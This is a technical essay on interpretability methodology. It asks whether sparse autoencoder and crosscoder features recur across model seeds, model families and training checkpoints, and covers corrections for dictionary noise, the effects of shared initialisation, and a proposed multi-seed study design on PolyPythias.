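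Neurons have an advantage over SAE features in this test because they are part of the model and the researcher doesn't have to train anything to find them. Comparing a model with itself would therefore give perfect matches. When a neuron in one model has no counterpart in another, the models' neurons differ, although the models may still represent the same information in different combinations of neurons.

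### Features in two one-layer transformers

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers and found a median correlation of 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. The transformers differed only in their random seeds, so these correlations measure cross-model reproduction in the strict sense.

They also checked whether features that fire together have the same effect. In a one-layer model, each feature raises or lowers the score of every possible next token by a fixed amount per unit of activity, called its logit weight for that token. The two models' features for Arabic script had an activity correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two features had an activity correlation of 0.98 and a negative correlation between their logit weights. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS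 ONE* in citations, and predict the full stop that follows, but their weights on thousands of irrelevant tokens are mostly noise.

Bricken and colleagues then multiplied each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next. By this measure, features that fired together usually helped predict the same tokens. Activity is therefore a reasonable guide to function in a one-layer model. Logit weights alone would have understated the agreement. Deeper models are harder to judge because later layers can transform a feature's contribution before it reaches the output.

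To interpret the 0.72, we would also need the same-model baseline for these transformers.

### Features in four model families

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports both a cross-model figure and a same-model baseline, although it compares models from different families rather than different seeds of one architecture. It uses Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

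These models divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers extended each model's span of tokens until all four spans covered the same text, then compared the activations at the last token of each span. In 93% of cases a single token from each model was enough, so differences in tokenization probably explain little of the disagreement.

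They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 features on each model and matched every feature to its best match in each of the other dictionaries. The median correlation was 0.45, and it ranged from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs of models. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different dictionary seeds reached 0.77. So SAEs differ somewhat even when trained on the same model, and they differ much more across model families. But the 0.77 baseline comes from a single pair of SAEs on one of the four models, and the other three may have different baselines.

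The 0.45 is higher than chance would produce. Matching the raw coordinates of the activations instead of features gave a median of 0.14. Chance correlations are higher for rare features, but still only about 0.1 for the rarest ones compared here. Those features fired 10 times in 100,000 positions, and the best match among a thousand unrelated candidates this rare would typically share one of those 10 positions.

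Moving from the Transformer to Mamba is a larger change of architecture, because Mamba carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE features from the two and found that most were similar. The number of features that count as similar depends on the threshold, so this result may not be more optimistic than a median of 0.45.

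### Similar spaces without matching features

Researchers can also compare two dictionaries as a whole. Lan and colleagues first paired features by activation correlation, then tested whether the paired features had a similar arrangement in both dictionaries. They used two measures that ignore rotation:

- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the main directions in each set of decoder vectors, then measures how strongly the best linear combinations of them correlate across the pairs.
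- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each dictionary, then correlates the two sets of distances.

They compared each score with scores from random pairings. The main comparisons were between related models, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, rather than between seeds. Dictionaries from the models' middle layers were highly similar by these measures.

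These scores cover only the features that passed several filters. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features had the same partner. This is reasonable for their purpose, since forcing a partner on every feature would add noise. But the score could be equally high whether the remaining pairs made up 80% of a dictionary or 5%.

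Even for those pairs, a similar arrangement doesn't imply that the individual features match. Suppose the pairing always gets the topic right but the feature wrong, linking each feature for French text to the wrong French feature in the other model. If features on the same topic point in similar directions, the distances between topics will still agree. The RSA score would then be higher than for random pairings, even though no feature was matched correctly. Lan and colleagues partly address this problem with a stricter test, run on specific topics such as emotions, that shuffles the pairs within the topic.

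The plane example shows that SVCCA can be misleading too. One of the example's two dictionaries is a 60° rotation of the other, so SVCCA would give them a perfect score even though none of their features match. The unstable GPT-2 features studied by Gerasimov and colleagues are a looser version of this mismatch.

Studies that translate between models have the same limitation. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learns affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset) between the activations of models in the same family. These maps let an SAE trained on a small model initialise one for a larger model, which halves the training compute. This works only if the two activation spaces are organised similarly. But the second SAE inherits its features from the first, so a later match between them would be poor evidence that the larger model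 leads to the same features independently.

For seeds of one architecture, the main evidence of this kind comes from *Features of SAEs are universal*, which found that an SAE trained on one Pythia-70M model can reconstruct another's activations after a rotation. The paper behind that post, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), includes a further test on a two-layer transformer trained to process nested brackets. After a rotation, one seed's SAE explained at least 97% of the variance in another seed's activations. McCann also aligned the two seeds' weights as closely as possible and used one model to predict how disrupting each component would affect the other. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. Two models can thus have nearly the same activation space while dividing the computation differently among their components.

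### Agreement created by joint training

Training a single dictionary on several models at once avoids the need to match features between them, as a crosscoder does for checkpoints. Ognev and colleagues trained one on their four models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but entry $i$ stands for the same feature in all of them. Half the time during training, the sum of the four models' normalised scores determines which 128 features are active. The rest of the time, the scores of one randomly chosen model determine this for all four. The loss also trains each model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations.

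The resulting features agree much better across models than separately trained ones:

| Dictionaries | Models | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Four families | 0.45 |
| Separate, two dictionary seeds | One Qwen3 model | 0.77 |
| Joint, each model choosing alone | Four families | 0.79 |
| Joint, models choosing together | Four families | 0.90 |

Part of the 0.90 comes from the method of selection. When the models choose together, a feature is active at the same positions in all of them. Suppose that a rare feature's strengths in two models, when it is active, have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ but are otherwise unrelated. The correlation over all positions, including those where the feature is off, is then about

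$$\rho \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, this is 0.8, even though a high strength in one model doesn't predict a high strength in the other.

This kind of agreement can disappear when features are selected separately for each model. Ognev and colleagues tested SPARC, an earlier joint method, and found a median correlation of 0.94 with joint selection and 0.00 with separate selection. The second figure covers more than four times as many features, which explains some of the drop.

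Shared selection doesn't affect the 0.79 figure, but the training loss still encourages agreement. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the requirement that models reconstruct each other lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly optimises two of their three criteria for a shared dictionary, and they claim only that it is possible to learn one for these models.

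Four different models reach 0.79 with a joint dictionary, while two dictionaries for a single model reach only 0.77. The two figures come from different amounts of text, but joint training also removes a source of disagreement that the baseline includes. In the plane example, separate SAEs may learn different sets of three features, while a joint dictionary uses one set for every model. This is useful if the goal is a common vocabulary, but it doesn't show that separate SAEs would find the same features.

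Adding a model after the dictionary has been trained better tests whether the features fit models that weren't used to learn them. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the models, then fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. When the first three models determined which features were active at every position, the fourth model's reconstruction explained 94% to 96% as much variance as its own separate SAE did. This is good evidence that the models represent much of the same information, but weaker evidence about individual features, because the new encoder and decoder were trained to fit existing features.

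Shared features may also play different roles in different models. Ognev and colleagues scored how each feature affects a model's output and found an average correlation of 0.48 between models, well below the agreement in the features' activity.

### The crosscoder's preference for shared features

Ordinary crosscoders also favour shared features, even without a loss term that makes models reconstruct each other. A dictionary entry for a concept that both models have reduces the reconstruction error of both, rather than just one. If the dictionary is too small to represent every concept, it therefore tends to represent the shared ones.

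In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained crosscoders on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts. Each of the two simulated models had a small set of concepts that the other lacked. Every crosscoder design they tried learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

A standard crosscoder was also trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have different architectures. Even the features most specific to one model still had some decoder weight in the other. For the 500 features most specific to Llama, Llama's decoder direction averaged 89% of the two directions' combined length, or about eight times the length of Qwen's. We can't tell from this result alone whether Qwen has weak versions of these features or the crosscoder failed to separate them.

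Their remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model and prevent those entries from reconstructing the other model. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. The method can't measure how many features two models share, because the researcher decides in advance how many entries to reserve.

Crosscoders with an L1 penalty can make the opposite error and treat shared features as exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. These models aren't independently trained, since one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, but the problem comes from the loss and could affect any pair. For a feature of strength $z_i$, the penalty is proportional to

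$$z_i\big(\lVert w_i^{A}\rVert + \lVert w_i^{B}\rVert\big).$$

If a feature is weaker in model $A$, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero even though the model still represents it. As with checkpoints, the penalty is no higher if a shared concept has a separate entry for each model.

Minder and colleagues found that many of the 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model were artefacts of these two problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided them because it has no penalty that shrinks directions, and it limits the number of active features, so splitting a concept into two entries uses up two of them. A crosscoder can therefore make two models appear to share more or less than they do, depending on its loss and size.

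### PhysSAE and the stability of effects

*PhysSAE* varies both the model seed and the dictionary seed, although its networks are tiny and solve physics equations instead of modelling language. For each of six equations, the researchers trained three networks from different seeds, then three SAEs on each network, 54 in total.

Dictionaries trained on the same network had few features in common. Their matched cosines averaged about 0.35, and only 1.5% of features scored above 0.7, so there was no large subset of well-matched features. The average was only slightly above chance, which is 0.31 by the earlier formula for 512 random directions in 128 dimensions and about 0.27 by a finer calculation.

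The researchers argue that the effects of features are stable even though the features aren't. They removed one feature's contribution from the last hidden layer, then found the smallest fraction of the equation's space and time domain that contained 80% of the change in the output. A small fraction means the effect is localised. They report that this fraction had a standard deviation below 0.05 across network seeds for four of the six equations. But the table they cite gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. These spreads may include differences between physical quantities as well as between seeds, in which case the table doesn't show how stable localisation is across seeds.

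Even if localisation is stable, it is weak evidence that the networks learned the same features. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so removing feature $i$ changes it by

$$\Delta u = z_i\, W_{\text{out}} w_i$$

at each point. For a given feature, $W_{\text{out}} w_i$ is constant, so the size of the change is proportional to the feature's strength. The measure therefore depends only on where the feature is active. SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty could produce similar values in every network, even if their features responded to different things.

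The controls don't help much either. The researchers compared features that track a physical quantity with other features of similar average strength. By the paper's definition, the tracking features had more localised effects for only two of the six equations, but the researchers count the opposite result on the other four as a success.

A better sign of reproduction is that different networks had features tracking the same physical quantities. For the heat equation, the best correlation between a feature and the gradient of the solution averaged 0.85 over the three networks, with a spread of 0.04. The researchers compared each network's features with a known physical quantity, so they didn't have to match one dictionary with another. But this is the best result from many features and several SAEs. The significance test also probably sets the chance level too low, because it shuffles the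 points of a smooth field, and two unrelated smooth patterns can correlate far more strongly than shuffled ones.

Features can also recur without mattering for the behaviour under study. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a copy fine-tuned on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Features specific to the fine-tuned copy passed a test of reproducibility across seeds, but in 100 paired trials, removing them had no detectably greater effect on the mathematics task than removing random features of similar magnitude.

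## Separating dictionary noise from real differences between models and checkpoints

When a feature has no match in another model or at a later checkpoint, either the feature isn't there or the new dictionary failed to recover it. Researchers can use the same-model baseline to estimate how much each cause contributes, if the two are unrelated. Dictionary noise lowers match rates, and it can also make persistent features look more likely to recur in other models even when persistence and recurrence have no real connection.

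### Correcting one match rate

Suppose we take feature $i$ from one dictionary and look for it in a dictionary trained on another model or a later checkpoint. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the new model or checkpoint has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let $r_i$ be the chance that a new dictionary recovers the feature when it is there, which is its reappearance probability. A match requires both, so its probability is $h_i r_i$. If $h_i$ and $r_i$ are unrelated across features, the expected match rate $m$ is the product of their averages:

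$$m = \bar h\,\bar r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar h = \frac{m}{\bar r}.$$

The average $\bar r$ is the same-model baseline. With a baseline of 0.75, about what Gerasimov and colleagues measured in GPT-2, a cross-model match rate of 0.40 normalizes to $0.40/0.75 \approx 0.53$.

The corrected rate is relative to the first model. The baseline counts every feature in the first dictionary as present in that model, including any artefacts of SAE training. A corrected rate of 1 would therefore mean that the second model yields as many matches as the first model does with itself, not that all the features are natural.

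The correction overestimates persistence if the features that dictionaries recover easily are also more likely to persist. Suppose half the features have $r = 0.95$ and all of them persist, while the other half have $r = 0.15$ and 60% of them persist. True persistence is 0.80. The observed rate is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.15 \times 0.6 = 0.52$, and dividing by the average $r$ of 0.55 gives 0.95. Correcting each half separately gives 1.00 and 0.60, which average to the true 0.80, so it is better to group features by $r$ before correcting.

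The correction also assumes that dictionaries recover a feature equally well from both models or checkpoints. If the baseline is 0.55 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.70 at the later one, an observed rate of 0.44 could mean true persistence of 0.80 or 0.63, depending on the baseline used, so reporting both is safest. Even the later baseline isn't quite right, because it describes the later dictionary's features rather than the earlier dictionary's. When an SAE fails badly at one checkpoint, as in the collapsed last layer of Pythia-160M, this kind of correction won't help.

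Unrelated features sometimes match as well. If a feature that the new dictionary didn't recover still finds a false match with probability $f$, both the observed rate $m$ and the measured baseline $b$ are too high. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\bar h = \frac{m - f}{b - f}.$$

For decoder directions and a cutoff of 0.7, $f$ is normally close to zero, but it can be larger for activation scores on rare features. A shared offset can also raise it. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160M. The average cosine between the directions of the cluster centres was 0.36, which fell to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation. SAE directions that stay close to such centres will look alike whatever they represent.

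Dividing the observed rate by a small baseline magnifies any error in that rate. With a baseline of 0.55, an error of 0.02 becomes about 0.04. With a baseline of 0.025, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.40, which makes the corrected rate nearly useless.

Average similarity scores need a slightly different correction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, measures each model's reliability as the agreement between its results across four seeds (six pairs). If two models have reliabilities $r_A$ and $r_B$, their results can't be expected to correlate by more than $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, for example, the ceiling is 0.85. The corrected value is the raw correlation divided by this ceiling. The ceiling uses both reliabilities because both measurements are noisy, whereas a match rate takes the first dictionary's features as given and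 depends only on whether the second recovers them. The paper reports every corrected value next to the raw one and treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed. Both practices would be useful for match rates too.

### How noise can link the two tests

To see how dictionary noise can create a false link between persistence and cross-model reproduction, consider an invented example. Half the features have $r = 0.95$ and half have $r = 0.15$. True persistence is 0.8 and true cross-model reproduction is 0.5. The two are independent of each other and of $r$, so knowing that a feature persists tells us nothing about whether another model has it. The researcher uses one new dictionary for each test and gets these rates:

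| | Features with $r = 0.95$ | Features with $r = 0.15$ | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match at the later checkpoint | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Match in the other model | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| Match in both | 0.361 | 0.009 | 0.185 |

Among features with a match at the later checkpoint, $0.185/0.44 = 0.42$ also have a match in the other model. Among the rest, the share is $(0.275 - 0.185)/0.56 = 0.16$. Persistent features thus look 2.6 times as likely to be reproduced. This link is spurious, because a match at the later checkpoint mostly indicates that the feature is easy to recover. Within each half, the link disappears. In the first column, for instance, the product of the two match rates is $0.76 \times 0.475 = 0.361$, which is exactly the joint rate.

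In general, if true persistence is $p$ and true reproduction is $q$, the joint rate exceeds the product of the two observed rates by

$$p\,q\,\overline{r^2} - (p\,\bar r)(q\,\bar r) = p\,q\,\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

Any variation in $r$ therefore produces a false link, and $r$ varies a lot in real dictionaries. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, 52% of features almost always reappeared and 10% almost never did. With the same true rates of 0.8 and 0.5, that distribution would make persistent features look roughly 1.5 times as likely to be reproduced. The ratio would be higher if $r$ also varies within the remaining 38%.

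We correct the joint rate by dividing it by the mean of $r^2$, because two new dictionaries both have to recover the feature. In the example, this mean is $(0.95^2 + 0.15^2)/2 = 0.4625$, and the corrected rate is $0.185/0.4625 = 0.40$, the true value. Dividing by the square of the mean, $0.55^2 = 0.3025$, would give 0.61, which is impossible because only half the features are in the other model.

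The mean of $r^2$ has to be estimated from a few dictionaries. If a feature has matches in $x$ of $N$ further dictionaries from the same model, then

$$\frac{x(x-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

has an expected value of $r^2$. Simply squaring $x/N$ gives a figure that is too high on average. With three further dictionaries, the example would yield 0.49 instead of 0.4625. The formula needs at least two further dictionaries, so a study with only two dictionaries per model can correct its separate match rates but not its joint rate.

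### Dictionaries with the same starting weights

Everything so far assumes that the dictionaries are independent. If they start from the same random weights, they can match because neither has moved far from those weights, and the match rate is then too high instead of too low.

Brzozowski and Chung showed how large this effect can be by re-examining archetypal SAEs. In this design, each direction is a weighted average of representative activations, with room for a limited adjustment. Its developers had reported that it gives more stable dictionaries. But each run started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same kind of start, and it agreed across runs even better than the archetypal SAE did. These are the average cosines between matched features:

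| SAE and starting directions | DINOv2 (images) | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Archetypal, shared cluster centres | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| TopK, shared cluster centres | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Cluster centres give the runs a shared starting point, but they may also give them a better one, because the centres come from the data. Giving each run centres from a different sample of activations would separate the two effects.

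A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by giving the archetypal SAEs separate random starts. The average distance (one minus the cosine) from a feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to about 0.17, so the archetypal design slowed convergence. With shared starts, the distance stayed at zero. Brzozowski and Chung call agreement at the end of training "stability" and convergence from different starts "stabilization". Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. They recommend plotting the distance between dictionaries throughout SAE training, since a curve that begins at zero can't show convergence.

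Training dictionaries from the same starting weights probably inflates measured persistence across checkpoints more than measured reappearance across models, because checkpoints of one run have more similar coordinates than separately trained models do. A study that reuses one dictionary seed may therefore find that features persist through training but don't reappear across models, even if persistence and reappearance are equally common.

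A shared start can inflate the corrected rate without pushing it above 1. In the invented example, suppose a shared start raises the chance of recovering the harder half at the later checkpoint from 0.15 to 0.25. Observed persistence becomes 0.48, and dividing by the independent baseline of 0.55 gives a corrected rate of 0.87, which is too high but looks plausible. If the chance rises to 0.75 instead, the corrected rate is 1.24, which is obviously wrong.

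A comparable baseline is hard to build for SAEs that share starting weights. Two SAEs trained with the same starting weights, activations and data order would be identical. Changing the data order gives a baseline below 100%, but there is no reason to expect the shared start to inflate it by the same amount as it inflates matches between checkpoints.

Starting one SAE from another's finished weights, as SAE-Track does, strengthens this dependence. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* to study language models adapted to process images. They took SAEs trained on the original language models, continued training them on the adapted models, and looked for features whose directions had rotated. Changing the dictionary seed wouldn't make the two SAEs independent, because the second starts from the first's weights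 instead of random ones.

As with SAE-Track, a large rotation is more informative than a small one. But Batra and colleagues counted features as reoriented if they responded to images and had cosines in the lowest quarter, and there would be a lowest quarter even if the adaptation had changed nothing. A useful baseline would be to continue training the inherited SAE on the *original* model for just as long and measure how far its features rotate.

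### Pruned models that match too well

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* seems to contain a serious case of this problem. The researchers removed up to 60% of the weights from three small language models, trained new SAEs, and asked which features survived. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also considers the activations that each weight multiplies. The study found that rare features survived much better than frequent ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, it reports these survival rates:

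| Pruning | Rarest fifth of features | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 30% of weights | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

However, the study's same-model baseline for Llama is only 2.3%. With 30% Wanda pruning, even the worst-surviving group had a survival rate about 25 times higher. This can't happen in the error model, because $\bar h$ is at most 1 and so $m$ can't exceed $\bar r$. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies the same bound to vision models. It decomposes each model's representation into dimensions five times and uses the agreement between these runs (a median of 0.84) as the upper limit for agreement between models.

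The most likely explanation is that each pruned model's SAE shared a seed with the original model's SAE. A looser matching rule for survival could also contribute, but it would have to raise the rate for independent dictionaries from about 2% to well over 50%. A shared seed would matter more if training was incomplete. The Llama SAEs left at least 36% of the variance unexplained, so many directions may have stayed near their random starting points. The study trained three to five SAEs in each condition, so matching the original model's first SAE with the pruned model's second would test the shared-seed explanation directly. If the survival rate falls to about 2%, the shared seed was responsible.

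A shared seed could also explain why rare features seemed to survive. A feature that seldom fires receives few training updates, so it may end near its starting direction in both SAEs and therefore match. Features that fire often move further, and after 50% magnitude pruning their match rate was 1.5%, about the rate expected from unrelated seeds. In GPT-2, where the seeds were independent, the features that reliably recurred fired more often than the others.

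The study's ablation test is also consistent with survival mainly reflecting starting weights, although it doesn't rule out other explanations. Removing features that had survived changed the model's output about as much as removing features that hadn't, with a difference of at most 1.2%.

The finding that Wanda preserves features better than magnitude pruning is better supported. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also found that magnitude pruning degrades SAEs most, and attributes this to the larger disturbance it causes along directions where the layer's inputs vary most. The first study also applied public Gemma SAEs to pruned models without training new ones. After Wanda removed half the weights, these SAEs left less than 2.5% of the variance unexplained. Because the same SAE is used on both models, this result doesn't depend on matching features or on a dictionary seed. It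 shows that the old features can still describe the activations, but not that a new SAE would find them.

### A design with 120 dictionaries

Measuring dictionary noise, persistence and reproduction together requires varying model seeds, dictionary seeds and checkpoints in combination. *PhysSAE* has part of this design, but no checkpoints. For language models, PolyPythias provides the necessary runs and checkpoints. A reasonable study could use five model seeds of the 160-million-parameter model, six checkpoints and four dictionary seeds, which makes $5 \times 6 \times 4 = 120$ dictionaries per layer. That is a lot of training but not unrealistic, given that Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2.

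Good checkpoints would be steps 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 143,000. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models begin to encode linguistic information between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and make most of their performance gains between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The 120 dictionaries form 7,140 pairs of four kinds:

| Model | Checkpoint | Pairs | What the match rate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
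| Same | Same | 180 | Same-model baseline |
| Same | Different | 1,200 | Persistence, reduced by dictionary noise |
| Different | Same | 960 | Cross-model reproduction, reduced by dictionary noise |
| Different | Different | 4,800 | Whether models learn the same features at different times |

The last kind matters because two models may learn a feature at different speeds. If one has it by step 10,000 and the other only by step 30,000, comparing both at step 10,000 makes the feature look specific to the first model.

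To test whether persistence and reproduction are linked, the researcher takes a feature from one dictionary and looks for it in a dictionary from a later checkpoint of the same model and in a dictionary from another model. The researcher then estimates the feature's reappearance probability from the three other dictionaries for the original model and checkpoint. All three comparisons need the same matching rule, and activation correlation is the natural choice because the models have different coordinates.

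The SAEs should all train on the same sample of text. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a blog post about GPT-2 small, compared SAEs trained on different datasets and found that between 6% and 29% of features matched. When only the dictionary seed changed, 55% matched in dictionaries of 12,288 features. The 6% comes from comparing children's stories with web text, an extreme case, but even two broad collections of text gave only 29%. If each SAE trained on text that its own model had recently seen, differences between the texts could look like differences between the models.

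### Grouping features by how easily they recur

With four dictionaries per model and checkpoint, a researcher can look for each feature of one dictionary in the other three. The researcher should use two of those three to sort the features by number of matches and the third to measure each group's baseline, then rotate their roles. If the same matches were used for both sorting and measuring, features with matches in all three dictionaries would have a baseline of 100% by construction. In the invented example, features that matched in both sorting dictionaries would match in the third 93% of the time.

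This gives three groups, with zero, one or two matches. Splitting each into rare, medium and frequent features makes nine. We split by firing frequency because it affects the chance level of activation scores and may be related to whether a model keeps a feature. Firing frequency predicts the reappearance probability only weakly, so it can't replace it. The researcher computes persistence, reproduction and the joint rate in each group, corrects them, and averages the results across groups, weighting each group by its number of features.

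Two sorting dictionaries give only a rough estimate of $r$. The classifier in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* could rank features more finely from a single dictionary, but it has to be fitted to SAEs with the same amount of training. Of the features the paper labelled either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

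For features with no matches in the sorting dictionaries, the baseline may be so low that the corrected rates are mostly noise. Searching all four dictionaries of the other model helps somewhat. If the other model has the feature and $r$ is 0.15, the chance that at least one dictionary recovers it is $1 - 0.85^4 \approx 0.48$. The chance of a false match also rises, so the researcher has to measure the baseline and the false match rate with four dictionaries too. If these features still have few matches, reporting them separately is better than letting them dominate a corrected average.

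Grouping features by $r$ can also hide part of a real effect. The features that matter most to a model's computation may be easier for SAEs to recover, last longer in training and recur in more models. If so, comparing only features with similar $r$ removes some of the link between persistence and recurrence that the study is looking for. Reporting the link before and after grouping shows how much of it is associated with ease of recovery, but not how much of that part is noise.

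### Five models, not 7,140 observations

The number of pairs makes such a study look far more precise than it is. The 960 cross-model pairs at the same checkpoint come from only five models, so one unusual model affects 384 of them. The checkpoints of one run aren't independent, so the evidence for persistence also comes from only five training runs. The thousands of features in a dictionary aren't independent observations either, because one SAE training run produced them all.

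A simple way to account for this is to leave out one model at a time, with all its checkpoints and dictionaries, and recompute the whole analysis. If $\hat\theta_{-j}$ is the result without model $j$ and $\bar\theta$ is the average of the five results, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(\hat\theta_{-j} - \bar\theta\big)^2}.$$

The corrections should be applied within this calculation, because the baselines are also estimates. Resampling models at random is an alternative, but the same model can be drawn twice, and comparing it with itself would wrongly count as cross-model reproduction.

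More dictionary seeds would make the baselines more precise, but the results would still rest on five models. PolyPythias has ten standard runs at this size, so a study could train the same total of 120 dictionaries by using all ten runs with three checkpoints and four dictionary seeds. This design would measure reproduction better but would be less suited to finding out when features appear and disappear.

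### Controls for the text and the sources of randomness

Some features may recur because every model reads the same text in the same tokens. Researchers can measure this using untrained models. Every PolyPythias run has a checkpoint from before training, and training four SAEs on that checkpoint for each of the five models would add 20 dictionaries. Features that match across these dictionaries can't come from the models' training. Researchers can then look for each trained model's features in the untrained models and report the ones they find there separately. A readable explanation isn't enough to show that a feature came from the model's training, because, as Gerasimov and colleagues note, earlier work found that SAEs on untrained transformers can also have features with plausible interpretations.

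Reproduction across models at early checkpoints needs similar caution, because models can agree early and diverge later. In PolyPythias, agreement between different models' answers to multiple-choice questions peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspect that the models at first chose the same wrong answers.

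As Brzozowski and Chung point out, some SAE stability studies change only the starting weights and others only the data order, so their figures measure different things. In the main design, each of the 120 SAEs should have its own starting weights and data order. For one model and checkpoint, the researcher can then train four more SAEs that differ only in starting weights and four that differ only in data order. If the SAEs in either set agree with each other much better than the four from the main design do, published baselines from SAEs that held the same factor fixed are too high for this study.

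The six special runs of Pythia-160M allow the same separation for the models, and training four SAEs on the final checkpoint of each would add 24 dictionaries. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used these runs to study which training examples move a model's weights towards their final values. The pattern across subject areas was very consistent when only the starting weights changed, and somewhat less so when only the data order did. SAE features needn't behave the same way. Models that differ only in data order begin with identical weights, so a feature could match across them simply because it was present before training and survived. This makes the untrained controls particularly important for that comparison.

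## Whether persistent features are the ones that reappear in other models

Nobody appears to have published a study that trains sparse dictionaries across checkpoints, model seeds and dictionary seeds together, so there is no direct answer yet. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis of Pythia checkpoints with new seeds, but they compared the number of long-lived features rather than the features themselves. McCann applied SAEs across Pythia-70M seeds and across checkpoints of a single run. This test measures how well a whole dictionary reconstructs another model's activations, so it can't identify which features have counterparts.

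Researchers have more often studied multiple checkpoints from multiple model seeds without using a feature dictionary. For instance, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) extends an analysis of attention heads to all 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M seeds. The most relevant study of this kind is about neurons.

### Universal neurons at three checkpoints

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds, at training steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of 400,000. They ran the models on 5 million tokens, chose one as the reference, and correlated each of its neurons with every neuron in the other four.

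Like Gurnee and colleagues, they call a neuron universal if its excess correlation over random mixtures of neurons is above 0.5, but they apply the cutoff to each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. The table gives the percentage of neurons that qualified at this cutoff and two others:

| Training steps | Cutoff 0.5 | Looser cutoff (0.4) | Stricter cutoff (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
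| 100,000 | 4.74 | 9.58 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 5.56 | 10.99 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 5.71 | 11.33 | 2.41 |

Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, so it shows only that most of these neurons had formed by then. Earlier checkpoints of these models are public, and a follow-up could use them to date the emergence more precisely. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used ten from the first 1,000 steps.

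Persistence here means the share of neurons universal at one checkpoint that are still universal at a later one. It was above 80% overall, consistently above 90% in the last two layers, and lowest in the middle layers, roughly layers 2 to 5. It was higher between 200,000 and 300,000 steps than between 100,000 and 200,000, and slightly lower over the whole interval from 100,000 to 300,000.

If being universal at one checkpoint were unrelated to being universal at the next, fewer than 6% of universal neurons would remain universal. If 80% of the original 4.74% remained universal at 200,000 steps, they made up 3.79% of all neurons. The other 1.77% were newly universal, about one in 54 of the neurons that hadn't qualified before.

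The 0.5 cutoff probably makes universality look less stable than it is. At 100,000 steps, 58% of universal neurons had an excess correlation between 0.5 and 0.6, and about as many neurons fell between 0.4 and 0.5 as exceeded 0.5. A small change in correlation could therefore move many neurons across the cutoff.

I think the result is decent evidence that neurons that reappear in another model also tend to persist. A neuron could stay universal while changing its meaning, if the other model also had a counterpart for the new meaning, but it seems more likely that most of these neurons kept responding to the same things.

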